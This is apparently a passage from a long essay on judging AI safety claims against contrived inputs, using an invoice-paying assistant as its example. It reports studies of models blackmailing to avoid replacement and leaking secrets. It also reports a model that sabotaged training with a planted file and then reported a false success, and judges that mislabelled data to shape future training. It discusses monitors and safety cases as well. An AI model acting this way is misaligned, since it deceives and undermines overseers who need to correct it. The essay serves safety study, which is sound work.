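If this is right, an auditor can check what the model computes on real training data for signs that it could turn harmful, instead of searching every possible input, because the model must in some sense already be testing for the conditions under which it would do so. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems. The humans always solve them, but perhaps only because they believe they will die otherwise, and they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Aliens who could read the humans' thoughts would discover this without having to offer them that chance.

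The argument fits the theft well. To open an account and move a firm's whole balance into it, the assistant had to take several steps in the right order, which it could do only with skills it uses every day. The failure therefore shows that the assistant can use those skills to do harm under some condition, though not what that condition is.

Christiano called the discussion extremely subtle, and the argument fails in several cases, such as when the harm takes no intelligence. The assistant can pay a wrong invoice with a single command, and a string of gibberish might trigger that command through a quirk in parts of the network that training hardly changed. The firm would lose just as much money, but the failure would be very weak evidence of how the assistant handles real invoices.

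The argument also assumes that the behaviour comes only from ordinary training. A dishonest trainer can edit the weights or add poisoned examples to the training data, and an auditor who sees only the clean examples may never see the harmful behaviour.

Learning during deployment is another exception. Evan Hubinger, who developed Christiano's ideas in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, points out that a model may run a learning process of its own, and that a guarantee about the model does not necessarily cover what it learns. Hubinger also describes models that behave well only because of a defect in their reasoning, and would become deceptive if they had more time to think or more information. In such a model, the reasoning that would lead to deception runs throughout training but never reaches the harmful conclusion.

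Even where the argument holds, the auditor may have trouble using it. A model that computes on every input which action would best serve its aims could behave well throughout training without a separate check for an opportunity. If it does have such a check, the computation may be too roundabout for anyone to recognise.

As a rule of thumb, the more skill a harmful response takes, the harder it is to dismiss as a quirk of a strange input.

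### The blackmail test of 2025

Most of the argument about impossible inputs has been about contrived tests, in which researchers write a story that is unlikely to come true and see what a model does in it. The best known is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. In its main story, a model working as an email agent for a fictional company reads that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair.

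According to Fortune (2025), the design left the model no real options except accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Aengus Lynch, a co-author of the study, who went through hundreds of prompts to get these results. The researchers kept adding details that left the model with fewer alternatives: the chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the deadline was close. Lynch reports that either a conflict between the agent's goal and its developers' or a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In other scenarios, models leaked secrets to a rival company or cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved someone's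 life.

The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the case was real. Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the case was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested.

A test may well understate the danger whenever the model recognises it as a test, but the researchers did not randomly assign whether the model believed it was being tested. More careful reasoning might lead a model both to suspect a test and to reject blackmail, in which case the suspicion would not be the reason it refused. Both blackmail rates are also far below the 96% in the main test, so raising the question of whether the scenario was a test may itself have changed the model's behaviour.

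The study presented none of these rates as forecasts. Lynch attributed the absence of such cases in real use to the limits on what agents could then do, such as being able to read emails but not send them, or needing a person's approval. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, conceded that the scenarios combined events that would rarely occur together and gave the model no way to compromise. He described the result as an existence proof that, in some situations, a model blackmails somebody although nobody told it to misbehave.

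### What critics said, and what the replies establish

Hubinger was answering nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who thought the study lacked a clear threat model. On this view, researchers should say which real situation would give a model such an input, and why its response would be wrong there. The blackmail story was so odd that nostalgebraist could not tell what its real equivalent would be.

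Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at Britain's AISI, make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the blackmail study shows models *can* produce harmful behaviour, but they think it shows little about how readily models do so or how often it would happen in the world, because nobody knows whether the same behaviour would occur in a less contrived story.

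Hubinger replies that developers train models not to blackmail people even in unrealistic situations, so the result shows that the training failed to generalise. A model that continues what it takes to be fiction is still doing something its developers don't want, and nobody can be sure that it never mistakes ordinary work for fiction. This is a good reply to the charge that the test is worthless, but it doesn't address Summerfield and colleagues' point about frequency.

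thezvi gives weight to another fact, which is that prompts tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on models from four other companies. That makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation. It leaves open the possibility that all these models had read the same kind of story about machines that fight for survival.

In the most informative response, nostalgebraist rewrote the story to make it more ordinary. In the new version, the company was only switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a rival's model, and its staff behaved professionally. Blackmail nearly disappeared, occurring in one of 30 runs. But Claude accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half of the runs. In many of the others, it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical reasons to stop the switch. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original study.

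Then nostalgebraist deleted one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. After that, the model no longer showed any signs of self-preservation in ten runs of one rewritten version of the story, but it still resorted to blackmail in the original.

A single failure in a strange story could have many causes. Researchers can change one feature at a time to find out which ones matter and whether those also occur in real use. The deleted instruction, for example, is something a customer might innocently write. Carlsmith sees this as a major advantage of studying AI systems rather than people, because researchers can quickly and cheaply rerun a worrying case in thousands of variations.

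### The same questions in 2026

Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment that will remove another model's ability to report on itself. The team overrules the agent and schedules the experiment.

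Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it found that the training program would load a cached file without checking it, so it planted a file of the right shape filled with zeros. The run appeared to succeed but changed nothing in the model, and Gemini reported a routine success. It disclosed this only when the project leader asked directly.

This failure is hard to dismiss under the rule of thumb from Christiano's argument, because finding the gap and planting a file that would load take ordinary programming skills. However, 10 of the 12 models tested never hid an intervention. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed the story by testing it on particular models.

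Another experiment answers two of the earlier criticisms, the lack of controls and the lack of acceptable options. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI system had obeyed its operator. In every transcript the system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They varied one sentence, which told the judge what the label would be used for:

| Judge | Told that "non-compliant" labels would train future models not to refuse | Told that "compliant" labels would be the ones penalised |
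|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% wrong | 16.7% wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% wrong | 3.3% wrong |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. When the researchers added an explicit option to decline, the judges mostly took it. But in the first condition, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%, even though both could have declined.

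This test is also less contrived than the blackmail story, since AI companies do use models to label training data. Models from other companies made far fewer errors on it, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

Real events have made some of the contrived stories look less far-fetched. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to pressure them into reversing the decision. Before this happened, a test based on the same story might have drawn the same objections as the blackmail study.

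### Models that recognise tests

A model may notice that a story is contrived, which can affect the result in either direction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it concluded that it was in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model, and it also hid its sabotage most often. It hid sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether suspecting an evaluation had an effect. The Claude models that broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests excused their actions on the grounds that nothing was real.

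The rate of harm in a contrived test can be higher or lower than the rate in use. A model may behave well because the test contains signs that it is being watched, or badly because the test contains signs that no one can get hurt.

Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being tested. They acknowledge that a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and they cite an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suggests this happens. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its rate of blackmail in the original story rose from 0% to about 7%, so a developer who saw only the first result would have been too confident.

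How much we can conclude from the 7% depends on how the suppression affected the rest of the network. Editing a model's internals may put it into a state that no input could produce, which raises the question of what "impossible" means.

### Improbable inputs

Some inputs are called impossible only because nobody expects them. If a guarantee's range includes such an input, a failure on it refutes the guarantee, however improbable the input is. If the guarantee covers only reachable situations and somebody excluded the input as far-fetched, the failure is a good reason to check whether the input really is unreachable. Anthropic, for example, had mistakenly thought its test models could not reach the internet.

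For an average-case claim, the probability matters, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes a way to take it into account. Christiano had suggested letting an adversary describe a type of input without having to produce an example. Such descriptions need limits. "An email containing a valid signature" is a fair one, but "an email that would make the assistant want to steal" is not, because the failure is part of the description. Hubinger would allow very general descriptions and weight each by the chance that it comes true in use. For any condition X,

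> Pr[ failure in use ] ≥ Pr[ X occurs in use ] × Pr[ failure, given X ]

If X has a probability of one in a billion per email and always causes a theft, a provider that handles ten million emails a day should expect one theft about every 100 days. If X can never occur, it adds nothing to the risk directly. But the failure on X can still change the estimated risk from another condition, Y, if the assistant makes its decision in the same way on both.

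An improbable failure is more informative when the harm looks deliberate. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident, so a system that sometimes chooses them should produce them far more often than a harmless one, even if both rates are tiny. A malign system pretending to be harmless will probably misjudge its surroundings now and then, and its response to a strange input may be one of those mistakes.

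### Inputs that contradict themselves

An email can state both that the finance director has approved an invoice and that the finance director has never seen it. Those statements can't both be true, but the email is still a possible input because anyone can write it. A fraudster might even send it to confuse the assistant. If the assistant then paid the invoice without a signed approval, that would be an ordinary failure.

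Contradictory *instructions* are different, because the system has to break one of them. Summerfield and colleagues discuss tests in which a model is told to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, a researcher may report that it resists shutdown. They suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about the desserts, the first test shows how it handles conflicting instructions and gives no evidence of a wish to survive. If it resists shutdown much more than the harmless conflict would predict, the difference needs an explanation.

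In the strictest case, no input produces the contradiction. A network might compute the same complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and do harm only if the two answers differ. They never do, so the network is safe on every input. The Alignment Research Center uses a very similar network to show how an analysis can go wrong. If the analyst models each layer separately and treats the two answers as independent coin flips, the estimated chance of a mismatch is 50%. Someone who changed one of the answers inside the network would see real harm, but that wouldn't be evidence that the network fails on any input.

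The edit in the suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 may have shown what the model does when it thinks a case is real, or it may have damaged the model's judgement in some other way. Comparing it with equally large edits to unrelated representations helps distinguish these explanations.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an input that would cause a failure exists. SHA-512, a standard function that turns any file into a 512-bit number, very probably produces all zeros for some file, but nobody has proved it. A model that turned harmful only when given such a file might therefore have no input on which it fails. Finding that rule in a model would still be alarming, because the rule has no innocent purpose and somebody or something must have put it there.

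### Inputs that falsely report an event

A tester can write that the firm's staff have died, that the developers have lost control of their model, or that the year is 2031. Even if the event has not happened, the assistant could receive the same input in real use, since fraudsters send false reports every day. If the assistant pays a bill because someone falsely claimed by email that the finance director had approved it, the lack of approval does not excuse the failure.

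False reports of an event can also show how a system would act if the event really happened. Hubinger notes that a deceptive model could use the date to tell training from deployment. A tester can check for this by putting a later date in the prompt, as long as nothing else in the input reveals the real one. If the model then misbehaves, the developer has found the failure before that date arrives.

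However, a fabricated report works as a test only if the model believes it. A tester can write a news story in which somebody has factored RSA-2048, but can't supply the factors. A model that waits for the factors and multiplies them to check will ignore the story, so the tester can't infer from its good behaviour what it would do with the real factors.

Models differ a lot in how often they believe that a test scenario is real. *VirtualCrime* (2026) questioned models about their behaviour in simulated crimes, and in some versions told them that a user was carrying out their plans in the real world. DeepSeek-R1 rated one version of this claim credible in 41.8% of runs and another in 94.5%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models almost never rated it credible. A good result from those four models is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if the claim were true.

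A model can also react to a report without believing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer in 4.5% of runs when the questioner made no claims about the real world or responsibility, and in 73.2% when the questioner made both. Yet it rated the claim about the real world credible in almost no runs. A change in behaviour after a false report may therefore be a response to the wording, so a tester should try the same report in several forms before concluding that the model acted on a belief.

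### When a failure refutes the claim and when it is evidence

A single failure refutes a guarantee if the input lies inside the guarantee's stated range, however contrived the story or unlikely the input, and even if the model treated it as fiction. The failure on the email about the dead staff therefore refutes a guarantee that covers all inputs.

If the input lies outside the range, the claim may still be true, but the failure is evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a sound system would fail the same test. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its assistant steals whenever it believes nobody will check. Suppose also that such an assistant would fail the email test 60% of the time, while a sound one would fail 6% of the time because the story confuses it. A failure is then ten times as likely from a thieving assistant as from a sound one, so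 it raises the firm's estimate from 1% to about 9%. If the story is so confusing that a sound assistant would fail half the time, a failure raises the estimate only to about 1.2%.

The same arithmetic applies to a pass. If a thieving assistant fails the test 60% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate from 1% to about 0.4%. But if the thieving assistant recognises the test and behaves as well as a sound one, the estimate stays at 1%.

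The firm also has to ask what its guarantee depends on. If a separate program blocks every payment without a signed approval, the assistant's attempt to steal in an impossible story doesn't weaken the proof about that program. But if the guarantee depends on the assistant's good character, the attempt is a serious problem because it casts doubt on the only reason to believe the guarantee. In that case, the firm should make the story more ordinary one detail at a time, bringing back the staff, the bank and the bookkeeper, to see whether the assistant still tries to steal in situations the guarantee covers.

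## Writing the range into a safety claim and judging it

The firm can only tell whether a failure falls inside its guarantee if somebody wrote the range down beforehand. Engineers often set out this kind of claim in a *safety case*. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to do significant harm in a particular setting, and notes that six British industries use them. For AI, it proposes that developers argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A worst-case guarantee allows no failures inside its range, so its safety case depends much more on where the range ends.

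### Six steps, in order

1. Name the forbidden outcome precisely enough that two people looking at the same payment would agree on whether it occurred.
2. Choose the range and give the reason for choosing it.
3. Test whether a useful policy could meet the guarantee over that range.
4. List the assumptions that keep the system inside the range.
5. Match the evidence to the range, and narrow the claim wherever the evidence covers less.
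6. State how the firm monitors each assumption, what happens if one fails, and when the whole claim expires.

The order matters because a firm that runs its tests before choosing the range will be tempted to draw the range around whatever passed.

Naming the forbidden outcome takes longer than people expect. Suppose a thief's email persuades the finance director to approve a forged bill. The director authorised the payment, so it doesn't break a guarantee against unauthorised payments. If the firm wants the guarantee to cover this case, it would need to forbid a different outcome, such as paying for goods that never arrived.

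For the third step, the quickest test is to write a simple program that meets the guarantee. For example, the program could pay an invoice if it has a valid signed approval and hold it otherwise, so it would never pay without a signature. The firm can run it on last year's invoices to see whether it pays 95% of the genuine ones within two working days. If nobody can think of such a program, the firm should look for two situations in the range that give the assistant the same input but call for opposite actions, because no policy can be right in both. If it finds such a pair and no fallback action is acceptable in both situations, it has to change the outcome or the range before it spends money on tests.

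### The range in European law

The EU's AI Act defines terms that can help in choosing a range. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of *intended purpose*: "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a sales brochure says that an assistant handles all of a firm's accounts email, that may widen the intended purpose, even if the manual lists exceptions.

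*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other software, including other AI. For example, an employee might forward private bills to the invoice assistant. A thief's email fits the definition less well because the thief isn't using the assistant. The Act covers cybersecurity in a separate article.

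The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks that may emerge in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and to evaluate any others that appear in data collected after release. The Commission's *Recital 65* includes risks from the interaction between the system and its environment.

These terms define a range for a risk assessment, which is less demanding than a worst-case guarantee. The remaining risk only has to be acceptable, and the provider only has to consider risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information. "Reasonably foreseeable" also tends to leave out the unusual combinations of events that a guarantee over reachable situations must cover. A dropped bank connection, a merger of two suppliers' records and a misleading old note are each foreseeable, but few people would foresee all three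 together.

The definitions have applied since February 2025, but most of the duties that use them do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left both definitions unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. An invoice assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the firm would be using the terms by choice.

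From 2 December 2026, a new rule bans companies from putting on the market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If the system has some other purpose, the ban applies when the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. This test is similar to a range of constructible inputs because it covers material that users can produce without much technical effort. A single image that nobody can reproduce would probably fall outside it.

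### Assumptions, and who checks them

Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify their *deployment assumptions* before analysing how the AI behaves. These are the parts of the argument that don't depend on the AI's behaviour, such as the claim that companies allowed to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. Different people can then check these assumptions separately. For example, security auditors can try to steal a model's weights without knowing how the developer trained it.

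An assumption needs careful wording if the AI itself could make it false. One of their examples is that outsiders will not steal the weights "without meaningful assistance from AI systems". Similarly, the firm could assume that no outsider can steal its signing key without the assistant's help, and test this by hiring someone to attempt a break-in. Whether the assistant would help depends on the model's behaviour and needs separate evidence. If the firm wrote only that the key is secure, it might test for outside break-ins and overlook the assistant, even though an OpenAI model found and used signing-key material during a test in 2026.

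Suppose the firm has cut its assistant back to the three actions described earlier: submit, hold or send a form. Bills above $500 need a signed approval. To save the finance director's time, the assistant may pay smaller bills on its own judgement. The firm's list of assumptions might then look like this:

| Assumption | How the firm checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The bank accepts payments only from the payment program | Software compares the bank statement with the program's log every day | The bank freezes outgoing payments |
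| Only the finance director and a deputy can use the signing keys | Both review a log of their own signatures every week | The firm cancels the keys and holds all bills above $500 |
| The assistant has only its three actions | A script inside its environment tries every night to open a web page, run a program and edit a supplier's record | The assistant switches off |
| Only the bookkeeper can change a supplier's account number | The bookkeeper phones the supplier about every change in the log | The firm restores the old number and holds that supplier's bills |
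| The model and the payment program are the versions the firm approved | Software compares version records at every start | The claim lapses until somebody repeats the tests |
| The bookkeeper reviews every small payment within seven days | The payment program records each review | The program stops making small payments |

These checks all concern facts the firm can look up. *Science of Safe AI* points out that monitoring a system in use is difficult because the monitor often has no correct answer to compare with the system's output. A monitor that looked directly for unauthorised payments would have this problem, because it would have to identify which payments nobody had authorised.

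The response can matter as much as the check. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one clearly and competently attempting to cause a catastrophe, and keeps them out of use until somebody approves the safety case again. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is then

> P(succeeds) / (P(caught) + P(succeeds))

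If the developer catches 95% of attempts, 1% succeed, and the developer shuts the systems down after the first catch, the chance that any attempt succeeds is about 1%. If the developer kept the systems running instead, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. Clymer and colleagues warn that they aren't, because a system that fails without being caught may learn something about the controls. To allow for this, they suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

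### Evidence that covers less than the claim

The evidence has to cover the same range as the claim. A proof about every request can support an all-input guarantee, and a calculation over a model of the firm can support one about reachable situations, if the model is right. Attack tests give evidence about constructible inputs. *Science of Safe AI* notes that ordinary testing gives no formal guarantee and may have little relevance to how people will use the system.

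Even careful developers can describe their evidence too broadly. Three days after publication, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, needed clarifications that narrowed what readers could conclude. One explained that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Another made clear that some passages on risk concerned failures similar to those already identified in that model, not every future alignment risk.

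A claim can also be limited to certain kinds of harm. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives sabotage its own threat model, names the AI models concerned and divides part of the argument into numbered claims, so a reader can compare each claim with its evidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post about the August edition, describes three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The post says this list is not exhaustive, so a low risk rating for all three would not mean that the models are safe in every other respect.

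Outside reviewers may see more of the evidence than the public does. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. The reviewers commented separately on whether the information was adequate and whether the analysis was rigorous. Separating the two helps in judging a range, because a firm can report its tests accurately and still draw too broad a conclusion from them.

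### When the claim expires

A safety claim needs an end date as well as a list of events that end it early. Clymer and colleagues call the period a claim covers its *deployment window*, and extending that window requires a new assessment, much as a nuclear certificate needs renewal. They also want independent auditors to keep checking whether the argument still holds, and regulators to withdraw approval immediately if it does not.

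A developer may want the same claim to cover its next model. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic based the argument on Claude Opus 4, stated the conditions under which it would also apply to a later model, and concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this extension to future models as part of Anthropic's argument, so a reviewer has to judge the conditions too. The invoice firm could likewise extend its claim to any new model that has the same three actions and passes the same tests. But if the argument relies on an assumption about the old model's character, passing those tests may not be enough.

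Renewing a safety claim on a schedule can miss a failed safeguard. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. But according to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August edition disclosed a gap in a classifier that had gone unnoticed by the company for eleven months, and Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Each renewal has to include a fresh test of the safeguards, since a missing filter may produce no errors to report.

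thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic did not have to disclose much of what the August edition contains. A buyer who relies on a claim should therefore ask for the right to hear about failed assumptions, including those that led to no known harm.

### Three written claims for the office assistant

The firm can now write one claim for each range. For the first, the forbidden outcome has to be something the payment program can determine from the request. A useful assistant couldn't keep a promise that it will never pay an unauthorised invoice, whatever it receives, because a forged approval can look identical to a genuine one.

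> **All inputs.** Whatever the assistant reads or writes, version 4.2 of the payment program will not send a payment above $500 unless its amount and account number match an unused approval with a valid signature.

The evidence for this claim would be a machine-checked proof about the payment program and a person's review of exactly what the proof establishes. Someone also has to confirm that the bank takes instructions only from this program, because the proof doesn't help if the assistant can log in to the bank's website. Tests of the language model are unnecessary because the claim holds even if a thief controls everything the model writes.

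The claim does not cover several ways to lose money. A thief could steal a key, forge a signature that passes the check, or trick the director into signing. A thief could also avoid the signature by splitting a false bill for $5,000 into ten bills for $500 each. One request that makes the program send more than $500 without a matching approval would refute the claim, even if a tester wrote that request and no assistant would ever produce it.

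For the second claim, the firm can return to the outcome it really wants to prevent:

> **Reachable situations.** From 1 January to 31 March 2027, while the six listed assumptions hold, the assistant at this firm pays only invoices that someone has authorised.

Here the firm needs a model of everything that can change a payment: the ledger, the supplier records, the approvals, the staff who can edit any of these, and crashes. An engineer then calculates which states the firm can reach, as in the earlier example of the crashing payment program. This is manageable for large bills but much harder for small ones, because the assistant pays those on its own judgement and nobody can list the emails that may influence it.

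The firm could leave small bills out of this claim, or it could have the payment program pay a small bill only if the bill matches an open order that an employee placed and uses the account number in the supplier's record. The second option would give the assistant less discretion, but the engineer would no longer need to predict its judgement.

Even then, the calculation covers only the events in the model. If nobody thought of a supplier reusing an old invoice number, the result may be wrong. An unauthorised payment made while all six assumptions held would refute the claim, as would showing that some sequence of permitted events could lead to such a payment, even if it had never happened. If the payment followed a failed assumption, the claim would still be true, but the firm would have lost the money and would need to find out why its checks had not stopped the assistant.

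The last claim is about outsiders, and it includes small bills that the assistant pays on its own judgement:

> **Constructible inputs.** This claim covers an outsider who can send the firm 1,000 emails in a month and has $10,000 for computing and all public information, but no signing key, copy of the model or inside help. Such an outsider has at most one chance in 1,000 of making the assistant pay an invoice that nobody authorised.

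The usual evidence is a series of attacks by skilled teams who know how the defences work and have at least this budget. If 30 independent teams all fail, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence only that a similar team's chance of success is below about 9.5%. To support a figure of one in 1,000, about 3,000 teams would all have to fail. The firm should therefore either claim a much higher figure, or stop relying on the assistant's judgement for small bills and base its argument on the payment program instead.

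The claim doesn't cover accidents, employees, or thieves with bigger budgets, and it may become false when somebody publishes a new attack. One success among the 30 teams would be strong evidence against it, because if the true success rate were one in 1,000, 30 teams would produce at least one success only about 3% of the time. A published method that works reliably within the budget would refute it.

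### What 300,000 clean tests establish

Many firms would try to support the claim about reachable situations with a large number of tests instead of a model. Suppose the firm draws 300,000 payment requests at random from some distribution, runs the assistant on each, and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

> (1 − p)^300,000

This falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 100,000. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on requests drawn from that distribution is below about 1 in 100,000. For a firm that receives 2,000 similar requests a month, a rate at that limit would mean one wrong payment about every four years. Across 1,000 such firms, it would mean about 20 a month. Neither figure is zero, so the tests cannot establish the worst-case claim even for the kinds of request they include.

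The result is even weaker for the requests that matter most. If 1% of the sample are forgeries, the firm has tested only 3,000 of them. Finding no failures among these puts the failure rate on similar forgeries below about 1 in 1,000. A thief sends only forgeries, and can write kinds that the sample did not include.

The calculation also assumes independent draws. If a program produced the 300,000 requests by changing the names and amounts in 300 basic emails, they may provide little more information than 300 tests. In the worst case, where all versions of a basic email pass or fail together, the limit is about 1 in 100. A reader can't tell from the total whether the requests were independent, so the firm should report how it produced them as well as how many there were.

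Clymer and colleagues call a rare but catastrophic failure a *black swan*. They consider black swans a fundamental obstacle to showing that every AI system in a large population always behaves safely, so they focus on arrangements in which individual systems can fail without causing a catastrophe. Similarly, a car with independent brakes on each wheel can still stop if one cable snaps.

### A payment limit outside the model

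A hard limit on payments is a simple arrangement of this kind. Suppose the payment program adds up the small bills it has paid without a signature since midnight, and refuses any payment that would bring the total above $2,000. If a wrong payment can go unnoticed for at most seven days, this period can touch eight calendar dates, so the total amount paid without a signature before anyone notices is at most

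> 8 × $2,000 = $16,000

This holds for every input, including those that nobody could have predicted. The proof is also short, because an engineer needs to show only that the day's total never exceeds $2,000 and that the bookkeeper's review stops further losses after a week. The payment program enforces the review date itself by stopping small payments if a review is overdue. (The bound does assume that the bookkeeper recognises a wrong payment on reviewing it.)

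The limit doesn't determine whether anyone authorised the payments. All $16,000 could go to a thief, in 32 payments of $500, without breaking the guarantee about the amount. A firm that advertised the limit as protection against unauthorised payments would be claiming something the proof doesn't establish.

Some details can make even the amount wrong. The program has to add each payment to the total before sending it, or a crash could let it send money that it never counted. If two copies of the program each keep their own total, the limit doubles. A refund must not reduce the day's total, because a dishonest supplier could return one payment to make room for another. The program must also reject standing orders, because a single instruction could lead to years of payments.

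The limit can also hold up genuine bills. If genuine small bills come to $1,500 on an ordinary day, it will rarely delay any. On a day when they come to $2,600, at least $600 worth will have to wait or get a signature.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a related argument for a much more capable system. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research for the company that built it, working in a datacentre with no outside connection. Two copies of the model debate whether answers are correct, and training rewards them for debating well. If all goes well, this limits the agent's errors to some fraction ε. Nobody can tell where the remaining errors will be or how much damage they might do, so Buhl and colleagues assume that each one has the worst possible outcome.

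They then argue that sabotaging the research would require at least Z bad actions, more than the error rate allows in one run. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be expected to make about ten errors, so it could not carry out a plan that needs 50 bad actions. The datacentre resets after each run so that errors cannot build up, and the company keeps training the agent during use to stop the error rate from rising.

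This argument considers the worst case for what an error does, but only the average case for how often errors occur. Buhl and colleagues say it works only in *low-stakes* settings, where it takes many bad actions to produce an unacceptable outcome. In a high-stakes setting, a single error could be enough, and retraining afterwards would come too late.

A payment limit can move the invoice assistant from the high-stakes setting to the low-stakes one. Without it, one wrong instruction could empty the firm's account, so Z is 1 and even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If small payments are capped at $500 each, a thief needs more than 32 of them to exceed $16,000, and the daily limit prevents that many from going through before the next review.

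The same kinds of problem can undermine both arguments. Buhl and colleagues list conditions that would defeat their argument, including an agent that becomes capable enough to do damage in fewer steps, runs that coordinate despite the reset, and staff who do not follow the procedure. At the invoice firm, somebody might raise the limit before a holiday, or connect a second assistant, with its own limit, to the same account.

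### Faults a judge should look for

Evaluators of a safety case usually see only what the developer chose to write. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that safety cases often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case with as much effort as the developer puts into the safety case, and that evaluators hear both.

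For the invoice assistant, an opposing team could start with these faults:

| Fault | Its sign |
|---|---|
| The firm fixed the range after seeing the results | The exclusions match the failures in the test log, or the range has a later date than the first test |
| The firm treats the test set as the range | The claim mentions all supplier emails, but the only evidence is a number of test cases |
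| Nobody monitors an assumption | It has no named person or automatic check, and the last check took place on the day of approval |
| "No attack was found" has become "no attack exists" | The test report gives the attackers' time and budget, but the summary leaves them out |
| The firm tested one part and made a claim about the whole | The evidence names a component that the claim does not mention |
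| Somebody widened the permissions after approval | The assistant's current settings differ from those in the claim |

Suppose the 300,000 tests had produced three wrong payments, all from emails in Portuguese, and the firm had then excluded Portuguese from the range and reported no failures. It may have a good reason for the exclusion, since it can send those emails to a person. But it chose the exclusion because of the results, and other languages or unusual layouts may cause the same failure. With three failures on the original range, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 2.6 in 100,000. To claim a lower limit for the new range, the firm should write down the exclusion before testing on fresh requests.

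Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even if the range stays the same. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 5% chance of passing all 300,000 tests. If the firm tests 20 such versions on separate samples and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A judge should therefore ask how many versions the firm tested. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This addresses part of the problem, but a firm can set its threshold in advance and still keep testing versions until one passes.

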